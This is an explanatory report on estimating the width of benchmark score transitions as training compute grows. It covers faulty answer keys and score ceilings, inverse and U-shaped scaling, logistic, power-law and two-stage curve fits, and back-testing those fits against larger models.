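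The measured share of faulty questions also depends on what counts as a fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Its criteria include unstated assumptions in the task, which may not stop a strong model from answering correctly. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised 1,143 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and marked another 689 as uncertain. But it counts errors in the worked solutions as defects, and these don't affect scoring when the final answer is right. Models' average scores were 7 to 10 points higher on the verified benchmark as a whole, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

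A direct estimate of the ceiling is more useful than any of these rates. *Jais 3* (2026) quotes one for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart to MMLU, where incorrect answer keys limit the practical maximum score to about 96%.

### When models match the wrong keys

A model may match a wrong key because it makes the same mistake as the question's author, or because the question and its key were in the training data. Either way, q goes up and scores can exceed the ceiling. If a model had memorised half the wrong keys in the four-option example, it could score 97%. That is a normalised score of 1.04, so its log-odds are undefined. If larger models memorise more, the top of the curve keeps rising and the transition looks wider than it is.

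Gema and colleagues saw a possible sign of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. But in both subjects most of the faulty questions had several correct answers, and a capable model will often choose the one in the answer key without having seen the key.

Land and Bikel have stronger evidence of wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which more capable models were less likely to agree with the key. They fitted two curves to each question, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0, and treated the key as suspect if the curve with a ceiling of 0 fitted better. A panel of strong models judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspect questions.

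Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would like them. On tests of which response people prefer, it agreed with 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had trained on the benchmark questions or on data that resembled them too closely. On factual multiple-choice tests, reward models did not agree with wrong keys unusually often.

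### When to fix the limits and when to estimate them

The floor should normally come from the format of the test. If the weakest models score well above or below it, the analyst should look at their responses before using the fit to estimate a different floor.

The best way to set the ceiling is to remove the faulty questions and rescore every model, which brings the ceiling close to 100%. That requires results for individual questions. If only total scores are available, auditing a random sample of questions gives an estimate of e, and the ceiling is at least as high as the best score of any model that hasn't memorised the answer key. The accuracy of human experts is a poor substitute because experts make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page puts PhD-level experts at 65% on GPQA Diamond, below the 70% that Epoch AI measured for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September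 2024.

Estimating the ceiling from the scores makes sense only if several models, spread over a wide range of compute, have levelled off. When the data stop earlier, the fit can't easily distinguish a higher ceiling from a later midpoint. Even with 114 models, Land and Bikel worked in two steps. They first fixed each question's floor at chance and its ceiling at 1 to measure the models' abilities, then held those abilities constant while they estimated the floor and ceiling. On one question with a wrong answer key, the fit with these limits left free still gave a ceiling of 0.73, although the best models consistently rejected the keyed answer.

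If the ceiling is uncertain, the analyst can fit the curve at both ends of the plausible range. For MMLU, that range runs from 93.5%, if models match none of the faulty answer keys, to 98.6%, if they lose points only on the wrong keys. With the slope held constant, raising the ceiling across that range increases the width by only 7%. For the old FrontierMath, raising it from 57% to 100% increases the width by 75%.

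### Rescaling in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. It is based on the method of Ho and colleagues, whose original formula runs from 0 to 100% on every benchmark. They note that real scores may start higher or level off lower, in which case a benchmark's difficulty corresponds to the midpoint of its curve instead of a score of 50%. This also affects the slope, α, so for a four-option test with no faulty questions, a width calculated from their α would be about a third too large.

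Epoch AI corrects for this before fitting its current index, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It converts raw results to normalised scores, on which random guessing scores 0 and, where the benchmark's error rate is known, the highest possible score is 1. A raw 40% on a four-option test with no known errors becomes 20%, and a raw 30% on the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 becomes 53%. If a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI counts only the result on the corrected version.

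Benchmarks with unknown error rates keep a ceiling of 100%, so their transitions still look somewhat too wide. The index also uses each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning, which can raise weak models' scores above the floor. On a 198-question test with four options per question, the best of three runs of random guessing averages 27.6%, or 3.5% after rescaling.

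## Checking that the curve rises at all: inverse and U-shaped scaling

A floor and a ceiling are useful only if scores climb from one to the other. A logistic curve with a positive β assumes that the expected score never falls as training compute increases. On some tests it does fall, which researchers call inverse scaling. If the score later recovers, they call the pattern U-shaped scaling. A fitting program will usually return a width in either case, so an analyst should check for falling scores before trusting the width.

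### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the evidence comes from a contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which offered cash for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The entries were tested on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes and none met the criteria for a higher prize, often because they didn't show that the failure would matter in practice. Crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers on every winning task. This check was necessary because a test with a reversed answer key would also give a falling curve.

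McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of inverse scaling. On four of the tasks, what a model remembers from its training text overrides the prompt. Memo Trap, for example, asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models tend to prefer "fonder". Another four contain a distractor task, an easier problem that resembles the real one. Some larger models, for example, round a number to two decimal places when asked for two significant figures. Two tasks have solved examples in the prompt that are correct but share a misleading pattern. The last task, Modus Tollens, tests a rule of logic that people often misapply, and larger models may have learned the mistake from them.

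### The same tasks on larger models

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest model took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 4.5 times the most used for any model in the contest. Six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, four still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of the tasks. The eleventh, Prompt Injection, is measured by loss and is one of the four that showed inverse scaling.

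| Task | 1B (2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP) | 8B (3.7 × 10²² FLOP) | 62B (2.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 540B (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U |
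| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |

The largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The swings on Modus Tollens are less meaningful than they look, because the correct answer is always "yes" and a small change in a model's preference for one word can move the score from 100% to 0%.

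Hindsight Neglect has the clearest U-shaped curve. Its prompt contains ten solved examples in which someone takes a bet and the question is whether they made the right decision. In the examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model could get the answers from either the odds or the outcome. In the final question, someone takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The odds and the outcome now point to different answers, and the right one is "no" because the odds were bad.

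The smallest PaLM model scored 46.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20%, as it would if it usually judged by the outcome. The next size was back near chance, and the largest scored 88%. With 315 questions, the drop to 20% is about seven standard errors, far too large to be sampling noise. Unreadable answers can't explain the drop either, because the evaluators compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's models also fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, before GPT-4 reached 100%.

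The dip also depends on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one chain-of-thought example, the four PaLM scores became 55%, 57%, 91% and 97%.

### Why a score can fall before it rises

The explanation Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest is that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can do the real one. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, turn a version of this idea into a formula for NeQA, which consists of two-option questions with a negation added. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions and n the probability that it takes the negation into account. Then

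accuracy on negated questions = an + (1 − a)(1 − n)

A model that misses the "not" is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. The formula can also be written as

accuracy = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(2n − 1)/2

When a is above one half and n is below one half, the score is below chance, and learning more facts lowers it further. The score returns to chance when n reaches one half. In the invented example below, a rises by 10 points per OOM until it reaches 100%, while n follows a logistic curve with a width of 2 OOM.

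| Training compute (FLOP) | Original questions, a | Negation noticed, n | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 60% | 0.1% | 40% |
| 10²² | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| 10²³ | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| 10²⁴ | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 10²⁶ | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Neither skill gets worse at any step, but the score on the negated questions falls by about half before it recovers. GPT-3's results match the falling part of this U-shaped curve. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, accuracy on 100 original questions rose from 44% to 76%, while accuracy on the negated versions fell from 54% to 33%. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues drew those questions from subsets where scores on the originals clearly rose with model size, so the fall is probably steeper than on NeQA as a whole.

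They also produced the different shapes by changing the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences expressing a positive or negative opinion, and varied how many contained a negation. When 0.01% of the sentences contained one, larger models did worse on negated test sentences. At 0.1% the scores were U-shaped, and at 1% they rose with model size. This supports the idea that scores dip when the training text contains few examples of the harder skill, so that models learn it late.

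### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Scores on some of a benchmark's questions can also fall without the total score falling. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo, looks for such falls in benchmarks whose total scores stay flat and then rise suddenly. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the listed options. They measured a question's difficulty by its average score among models trained with less than about 10²²·⁵ FLOP, the compute at which MMLU accuracy starts to rise suddenly.

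On the hardest questions, scores fell and then rose as compute increased. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again, which Wu and Lo call an inverted U followed by steady improvement. These movements roughly cancel out while the overall score is flat. If three successive models scored 40%, 45% and 40% on the easy half of a test and 10%, 5% and 10% on the hard half, all three would average 25% and would seem to have learned nothing. The overall score starts to rise sharply when scores on the easy questions begin to rise again, along with those on the hard ones. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks.

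Distractors may explain the results on the hard questions. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics, and small models gave more probability to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They did not test either explanation directly.

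Sorting the questions by the small models' scores may exaggerate the effect, because those scores also form the early part of each curve. If many small models tend to answer A, for example, questions whose answer is A will look easy and the others hard, and both groups' scores will move back towards the average in models without that tendency. However, the same procedure produced no such pattern on HellaSwag, ARC or a BIG-Bench task about stories, which suggests that sorting isn't the whole explanation. When the groups were scored by plain accuracy instead of probability, the hardest ones fell to nearly zero and stayed there, so the upturn was no longer clear.

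Wu and Lo forecast the rise with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They divide the questions into three difficulty groups and use only models below the takeoff point. They fit a quadratic in log compute to the hard group's scores and a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's, then extend both curves and average them. A straight line relating score to accuracy among these small models converts the average into an accuracy forecast. On MMLU, the method predicted a sharp rise that a sigmoid fitted to the small models missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid also did fairly well but missed the acceleration.

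This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because Wu and Lo chose the takeoff point after seeing the whole accuracy curve. Much of the result also follows from the choice of polynomial, since a quadratic that has turned upward has to keep rising. Fourth- and sixth-degree polynomials gave poor forecasts for the hard group. Because polynomials have no ceiling, the method can suggest when a rise will start but can't give its width.

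### How often scores fall

The organisers of the prize chose tasks on which larger models fail, so the winners are weak evidence of how common falls are on ordinary tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. The other 28 include tasks where scores fell, changed direction or had no trend, but also noisy improvements and sudden S-shaped rises, which a logistic curve can describe. The share of tasks that a logistic curve cannot describe may therefore be well below 61%. They also plotted scores against pretraining loss on a validation text, not compute.

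The experimental set-up can also change the shape of the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that trained models on the same collection of web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one project and rose smoothly in the other, which used a different model design and number of answer options.

A more flexible formula doesn't always improve predictions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks. Logistic curves missed by 3.56 points on average, even with the true pretraining loss as input. A neural network with no fixed curve shape missed by 1.99 points, but it was also given the first fifth of each model's accuracy record. A formula that allows the curve to break between two regimes beat the logistic on only four of the ten main benchmarks.

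In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 individual questions, or 7.7%. Small models would beat large ones on some questions by chance, and Hakim selected these 115 because the small models did better on them. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these questions by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3, so overly long answers may be part of the reason the large models did worse. But the models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the original prompt would tend to reproduce the errors that led to a question's selection, while almost any new prompt might have removed some of them.

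Overall declines from the smallest to the largest model in a family seem to be much rarer. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, reports that scores on many subtasks go up and down as model size increases. But the smallest model in a family clearly beat the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%).

The state of the original prize tasks is less clear. GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown, one of the four tasks on which PaLM still showed inverse scaling, but scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which Wei, Kim and colleagues had counted as U-shaped. No one seems to have published a rerun of all eleven tasks against training compute with models from 2025 or 2026. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents new tasks on which scores fall as models use more compute to answer, which is separate from training compute. *Small-Scale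 Experiments* (2026) still lists inverse and U-shaped scaling among the obstacles to forecasting, and concludes that better metrics reduce such irregularities but don't eliminate them.

### Fitting a logistic curve to a U

If an analyst ignores the fall in PaLM's scores on Hindsight Neglect, the estimated width depends heavily on the chosen floor. With the floor at 50% and the ceiling at 100%, three of the four scores are below the floor. The closest fit is a curve that stays at 50% for those three and then jumps to 88%. Making the curve steeper always improves the fit, so the estimated width shrinks towards zero. If the analyst instead sets the floor at 0% and fits a straight line to the log-odds, the width is 10 OOM.

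The residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted scores, show the problem. For the line with a width of 10 OOM, they are +18, −30, −15 and +19 points, in order of compute. Sampling error is only about 3 points, and the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. A suitable curve would have smaller residuals with no such pattern. But residuals can't show falls on some questions that are offset by rises on others, which is why Wu and Lo needed results for individual questions.

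If the largest models have clearly recovered, the analyst can measure the final rise alone. The lower limit of that rise is the score of a model that always follows the wrong strategy. On Hindsight Neglect this is 0%, because the outcome always points to the wrong answer in the final question. Fitting the log-odds of the three largest PaLM models with this limit gives a width of roughly 2.4 OOM. Using the lowest observed score, 20%, instead leaves only two usable points and gives roughly 1.6 OOM.

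Chance is the wrong lower limit here because it cuts off the bottom half of the rise. In the NeQA formula, once a model answers nearly all the original questions correctly, its accuracy on the negated ones is approximately n. A lower limit of 50% then puts the 10% and 90% points at n = 0.55 and n = 0.95. On a logistic curve, those points are 2.74/β apart instead of 4.39/β, which makes the width 38% too small.

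An analyst who has results for individual questions can separate the questions that the wrong strategy answers correctly from the rest, and fit a curve to each group. The analyst should assign questions to groups based on their content or on scores from models outside the fit. For a test like NeQA, it also helps to measure question answering and understanding of negation separately.

Some data contain no rise to measure. PaLM's score on Redefine fell at every step, from 71.5% to 44.1%. In such cases, an analyst should report the fall and the range of compute tested, but not a width.

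## Fitting the curve and reading off the width

After choosing the models, prompt, floor and ceiling, an analyst can fit a curve in a few lines of code and calculate its width. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shape of the curve and how much of the rise the data cover.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Four developers have each trained two models, and all eight have taken a four-option test of 400 questions, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. The last column comes from the fit described below.

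| Model | log₁₀ of compute | Accuracy | Normalised score | Log-odds | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 21.0 | 32% | 10% | −2.20 | 34% |
| A2 | 21.5 | 37% | 17% | −1.58 | 40% |
| B1 | 22.0 | 53% | 40% | −0.41 | 47% |
| B2 | 22.5 | 62% | 53% | 0.11 | 56% |
| C1 | 23.0 | 58% | 47% | −0.11 | 65% |
| C2 | 23.5 | 69% | 63% | 0.53 | 74% |
| D1 | 24.0 | 83% | 83% | 1.58 | 81% |
| D2 | 24.5 | 88% | 90% | 2.20 | 86% |

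The quickest method is to fit a straight line to the log-odds by ordinary least squares. Its slope is β = 1.17, which gives a width of 4.39/1.17, or 3.8 OOM. But this method weights all eight log-odds equally, even though some are less precise than others. The sampling errors in accuracy for A1 and B2 are almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.4 points. In log-odds, the errors are 0.37 for A1 and 0.14 for B2, because A1 is closer to the floor, where log-odds change faster with accuracy.

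A better method works with the number of correct answers. If a model answers k of n questions correctly, and the logistic curve gives it an accuracy of p, the analyst chooses β and z₀ to minimise the following sum over all the models:

−Σ [k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)]

This is the negative log-likelihood of the scores when each count has the binomial noise of n independent questions. It weights each model by the precision of its score, and it can handle scores below chance. The least-squares line gives good starting values. For the eight models, the minimum is at β = 1.07 and z₀ = 22.7, so the width is 4.1 OOM.

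### An interval for the width

If question sampling were the only source of error, β would have a standard error of 0.07, and the 95% interval for the width would be 3.7 to 4.7 OOM. That interval is too narrow, because several models in the table are further from the curve than the sampling error of about 2.4 points would explain. Both B models score about 6 points above the curve, and the C models score 7 and 5 points below it. Developer B has a better recipe than developer C, which affects both of its models, so the eight models provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence about the slope.

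Resampling whole families takes this into account. The analyst draws four families at random with replacement, keeps both models from each family drawn, refits the curve and records the width. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the widths form the interval. Four families allow only 256 equally likely draws, so here the analyst can go through them all. The interval runs from 2.7 to 8.3 OOM.

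The upper end comes from 14 draws that contain only families B and C. In those draws, B's better recipe offsets much of C's extra compute, so the curve looks nearly flat. The lower end comes from draws that contain only A and B or only C and D, where recipe and compute improve together. An interval based on four families is rough, but it correctly shows that the data are compatible with very different widths.

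Another option is to give each family its own midpoint and estimate one slope for all of them. This removes the effect of differences in recipe between families and gives a width of 3.7 OOM. The interval is still wide, at 2.6 to 6.4 OOM, because two models half an order of magnitude apart reveal little about the slope. Families that span more compute would narrow it.

Published fits often come without an interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most methods for estimating scaling laws produce only a single best estimate. Ho and colleagues give error bars, but these show how far a model's capability or a benchmark's difficulty can move before the fitting error grows by 5%, which is a measure of sensitivity and not a confidence interval.

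### Two-stage fits and model ladders

The curve in the example is a two-parameter logistic because the floor and ceiling are fixed. Fitting the ceiling as well makes it a three-parameter logistic, and fitting both makes it a four-parameter one. In each version the width is 4.39/β, measured from 10% to 90% of the way from floor to ceiling, so a bad estimate of the ceiling changes which scores the width spans.

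A two-stage fit predicts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest example. A model ladder is a set of small models that a developer trains with the same recipe as a planned large one. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a separate model of each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, 16 in all. Training these models took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the compute for the two target models, versions of OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

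The loss in the first stage is specific to the benchmark. It is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Bhagia and colleagues fit it with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens. Fitting it to total compute alone worked less well, since a model trained on the ideal amount of text can use the same compute as a smaller one trained for longer.

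The second stage fits a four-parameter sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Over the last ten checkpoints of one 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on MMLU but 1.9 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Because of this noise, Bhagia and colleagues average the results of neighbouring checkpoints and discard those from the first 10% of each run. They also add an artificial point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, which keeps the fit stable when the small models do badly.

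For HellaSwag, the results are

L = 11.23/N⁰·²⁰ + 60.37/D⁰·²⁶ + 0.50

accuracy = 0.99 − 0.73/(1 + e^(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

Together, the two equations imply a width in orders of magnitude. The sigmoid runs from 26% to 99%. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the normalised score reaches 10% at 10¹⁸·⁶ FLOP, 50% at 10²⁰·⁵ and 90% at 10²⁴·⁵. The width is therefore about 5.9 orders of magnitude, with 1.9 below the midpoint and 4.0 above it. The largest run in the ladder used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so most of the range above the midpoint is extrapolated.

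The measured width also depends on the choice of ceiling. Loss cannot fall below 0.50 in the first equation, so accuracy cannot exceed 97% in the second. The transition is 5.1 orders of magnitude wide when measured up to that ceiling.

The same problem is much worse on MMLU. The fitted loss levels off at 0.45, where the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 77%. The sigmoid's 90% level is an accuracy of 93%. The combined curve never reaches 93%, so it has no width in the usual sense. The artificial point does not help, because it pins the sigmoid to 100% at a loss of 0, which the first equation rules out. The fit still predicted the MMLU scores of both target models to within a point, so a curve can predict the next model's score accurately and still be useless for estimating where saturation begins.

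Two-stage fits can fail in other ways. These MMLU scores come from cloze prompts. When Bhagia and colleagues used lettered options instead, accuracy stayed at chance, jumped, and then rose slowly, and no sigmoid in loss could fit all three phases. They fitted only the last phase, which leaves out the start of the transition. They also tried combining the two stages into one formula with seven free parameters. They could fit it only to the 16 finished models, and for CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size.

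*Item Response Scaling Laws* adds that the sigmoid stage is sensitive to the starting values of the fit. It instead treats a model's ability as a linear function of log compute and gives each question its own logistic curve. The benchmark's curve is then the average of the question curves, and the analyst has to find its 10% and 90% points numerically.

### Why the upper half is longer

The long upper half on HellaSwag follows from the form of the equations. Let R be the reducible loss, the part above the level that no amount of training removes, and suppose that it falls in proportion to C^(−γ). Let R₀ be its value at the midpoint and k the steepness of the sigmoid in loss. The normalised score is then

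s = σ(k(R₀ − R))

It reaches 10% when R is above R₀ by 2.197/k, and 90% when R is below R₀ by the same amount. Writing h for 2.197/(kR₀), those two points are at R₀(1 + h) and R₀(1 − h). Since each tenfold increase in compute divides R by 10^γ, the distances in orders of magnitude are

10% to 50%: log₁₀(1 + h)/γ

50% to 90%: −log₁₀(1 − h)/γ

The second is always larger, because each equal step down in loss takes more compute than the last. If h is 1 or more, the curve never reaches 90%, because that would require a negative reducible loss. h is 0.64 for HellaSwag and 2.7 for MMLU.

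Adding the two distances gives the width:

W = log₁₀((1 + h)/(1 − h))/γ

Suppose reducible loss has to fall by a factor of 2.5 between the 10% and 90% points, so h = 0.43. If γ is 0.15, the transition takes 2.7 OOM, with 1.0 below the midpoint and 1.6 above it. If γ is 0.05, it takes 8.0 OOM, with 3.1 below and 4.9 above. The width is inversely proportional to the loss exponent γ, so an error in γ affects the width as much as an error in the sigmoid.

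### Power laws and broken power laws

The direct power law from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, −ln Q = A/C^α, skips the loss stage. Taking logarithms again gives

ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

so least squares can fit it as a straight line. The paper excludes runs that score less than 5 points above chance, because their noise disturbs the fit. Whatever the value of α, the upper part of the transition is 1.6 times as long as the lower part.

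For HellaSwag, the fitted α appears to be 0.29, which gives a width of 4.7 OOM. This assumes that the column headed "A" in the paper's coefficient table contains e^(−α), an assumption that reproduces the paper's reported scores. The two-stage equations gave 5.1 or 5.9 OOM for the same benchmark at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The training data also differed, so the gap is not entirely due to the choice of curve.

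A broken power law is more flexible. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Here x can be training compute and y an error rate. The limit at very large x is a, the bend is at d, and c is the change in slope there when both axes are logarithmic. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is, and b sets the vertical scale. A curve that starts flat at chance has c₀ = 0. Its normalised score is then

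s = 1 − (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

When cf = 1, this curve is exactly a logistic in log compute, with β = 2.30/f. Smaller values of cf stretch its upper part. Even if the bend is perfectly sharp, the transition has a width of 0.95/c, because the error still falls along a power law after the bend.

| Curve | 10% to 50% (OOM) | 50% to 90% (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log compute | 2.20/β | 2.20/β |
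| Sigmoid in loss | log₁₀(1 + h)/γ | −log₁₀(1 − h)/γ |
| Power law for −ln Q | 0.52/α | 0.82/α |
| Broken power law with a sharp bend | 0.26/c | 0.70/c |

Caballero and colleagues note that their formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough bends, and even one bend requires six parameters. When *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* fitted the one-bend version to its 12 benchmarks, it placed every bend at more compute than the largest model had used. On GSM8K, the fitted upper limit was 152% accuracy. Such a curve may describe the observed scores well, but its 10% and 90% points can't be used to measure the width.

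### When the data stop too early

Fits like these go wrong because the lower part of a transition contains little information about the upper part. Well below the midpoint, a logistic is nearly an exponential, so a higher ceiling looks almost the same as an earlier midpoint. Scores from that region can determine β, but not the ceiling and the midpoint separately. The formula 4.39/β still gives a width, but the upper half of that width depends on the assumption that the curve is symmetric.

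The three curves below are for an invented free-answer test with a floor of zero. The first two are logistics with different ceilings, and the third is a power law for −ln Q with α = 0.19.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 10²¹ | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 10²² | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 39% | 39% |
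| 10²⁴ | 75% | 46% | 55% |
| 10²⁵ | 90% | 49% | 68% |
| 10²⁶ | 96% | 50% | 78% |
| Width | 4.0 OOM | 3.4 OOM | 7.0 OOM |

Up to 10²² FLOP, the curves differ by less than 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error of a 400-question test. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they differ by up to 29 points. An analyst whose largest model used 10²² FLOP could report any of the three widths with an excellent fit.

Real data produce the same ambiguity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* also tried the direct power law with a free ceiling. The estimated ceilings, such as 91% for HellaSwag, were plausible for three benchmarks where scores were already high. On WinoGrande and the question-answering test WebQS, the models used in the fit were still far from a perfect score, and the estimated ceilings were 78% and 51%, which the paper considers unlikely to be right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted benchmark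 scores against reinforcement learning compute, once with an S-curve and once with a straight line in log compute. Both described the observed range well, but the straight line has no ceiling and therefore no width.

Fixing the floor and ceiling doesn't help if all the scores are close to the floor. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a logistic running from 0 to 100% to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, both near zero. The fit predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which was 88 points too high. When two scores are near zero, a tiny difference between them can produce almost any slope in log-odds. Ho and colleagues suspect a milder form of this problem in their own results. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and the benchmarks probably look harder than they are.

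More careful fitting cannot supply the missing information. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit addition and averaged more than 1,000 runs for each amount of training data, which removed nearly all the noise. The curve bent at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples.

An analyst can check whether the data determine the width by fixing it at several values, refitting the other parameters each time and comparing the likelihoods. If widths of 3 and 7 OOM fit about equally well, the data do not determine the width. It is worth repeating the check with a second type of curve, since all fits of one type share the same assumption about the curve's upper half.

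When the best models are still below the midpoint, it is safer to report only the part of the rise they cover. In the last table, going from 10% to 25% takes 1.0 to 1.2 OOM on all three curves, even though their full widths differ by a factor of two.

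## Testing the fit on larger models

A back-test estimates how well a fitted curve would predict the scores of future models trained with more compute. The analyst holds out the models trained with the most compute, fits the curve to the rest and compares its predictions with the held-out scores. Holding out models at random would only test how well the curve predicts scores within the range of compute it was fitted to.

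To illustrate the method with the eight invented models from the previous section, suppose the analyst hides developer D's two models, which used the most compute. The analyst then fits the logistic and the power law for −ln Q to the other six by least squares. Q is the normalised score.

| | Logistic | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the six fitted models (points) | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Average error on the two hidden models (points) | 3.4 | 7.6 |
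| Width from six models (OOM) | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Width from all eight models (OOM) | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The power law is closer than the logistic to the six models in the fit, but its error on the two hidden models is more than twice as large. Adding the hidden models to the fit reduces the power law's width by a quarter and the logistic's by less than a tenth. This doesn't prove that the logistic is the right curve. Both hidden models come from developer D and score higher than either curve predicts, so D may have a better training recipe.

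### Why a close fit is not enough

Published fits also describe the scores they were fitted to better than they predict new ones. The usual measure of fit, R², compares a curve's errors with those of a flat line, so almost any curve that rises with the scores gets a high value.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fitted several curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested them on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The broken power law had the highest average R², at 0.993, and its predictions for the larger models were off by 2.0 points on average. The simpler direct power law had an R² of 0.986 and was off by 1.5 points. A two-stage logistic fit had an R² of 0.974 but was off by 4.7 points, which the paper attributes to first-stage errors carrying over into the second stage. The paper's benchmark-by-benchmark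 results give slightly larger average errors, 2.5 points for the broken power law and 2.0 for the direct power law, and each did better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a single training run of the open model OLMo-3-7B, then predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, every curve fitted those first steps with an R² above 0.9. But at the end of the run, the curve based on loss was off by 9.4 points, and a sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps was off by 10.5.

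### Epoch AI's test on BIG-Bench and MMLU
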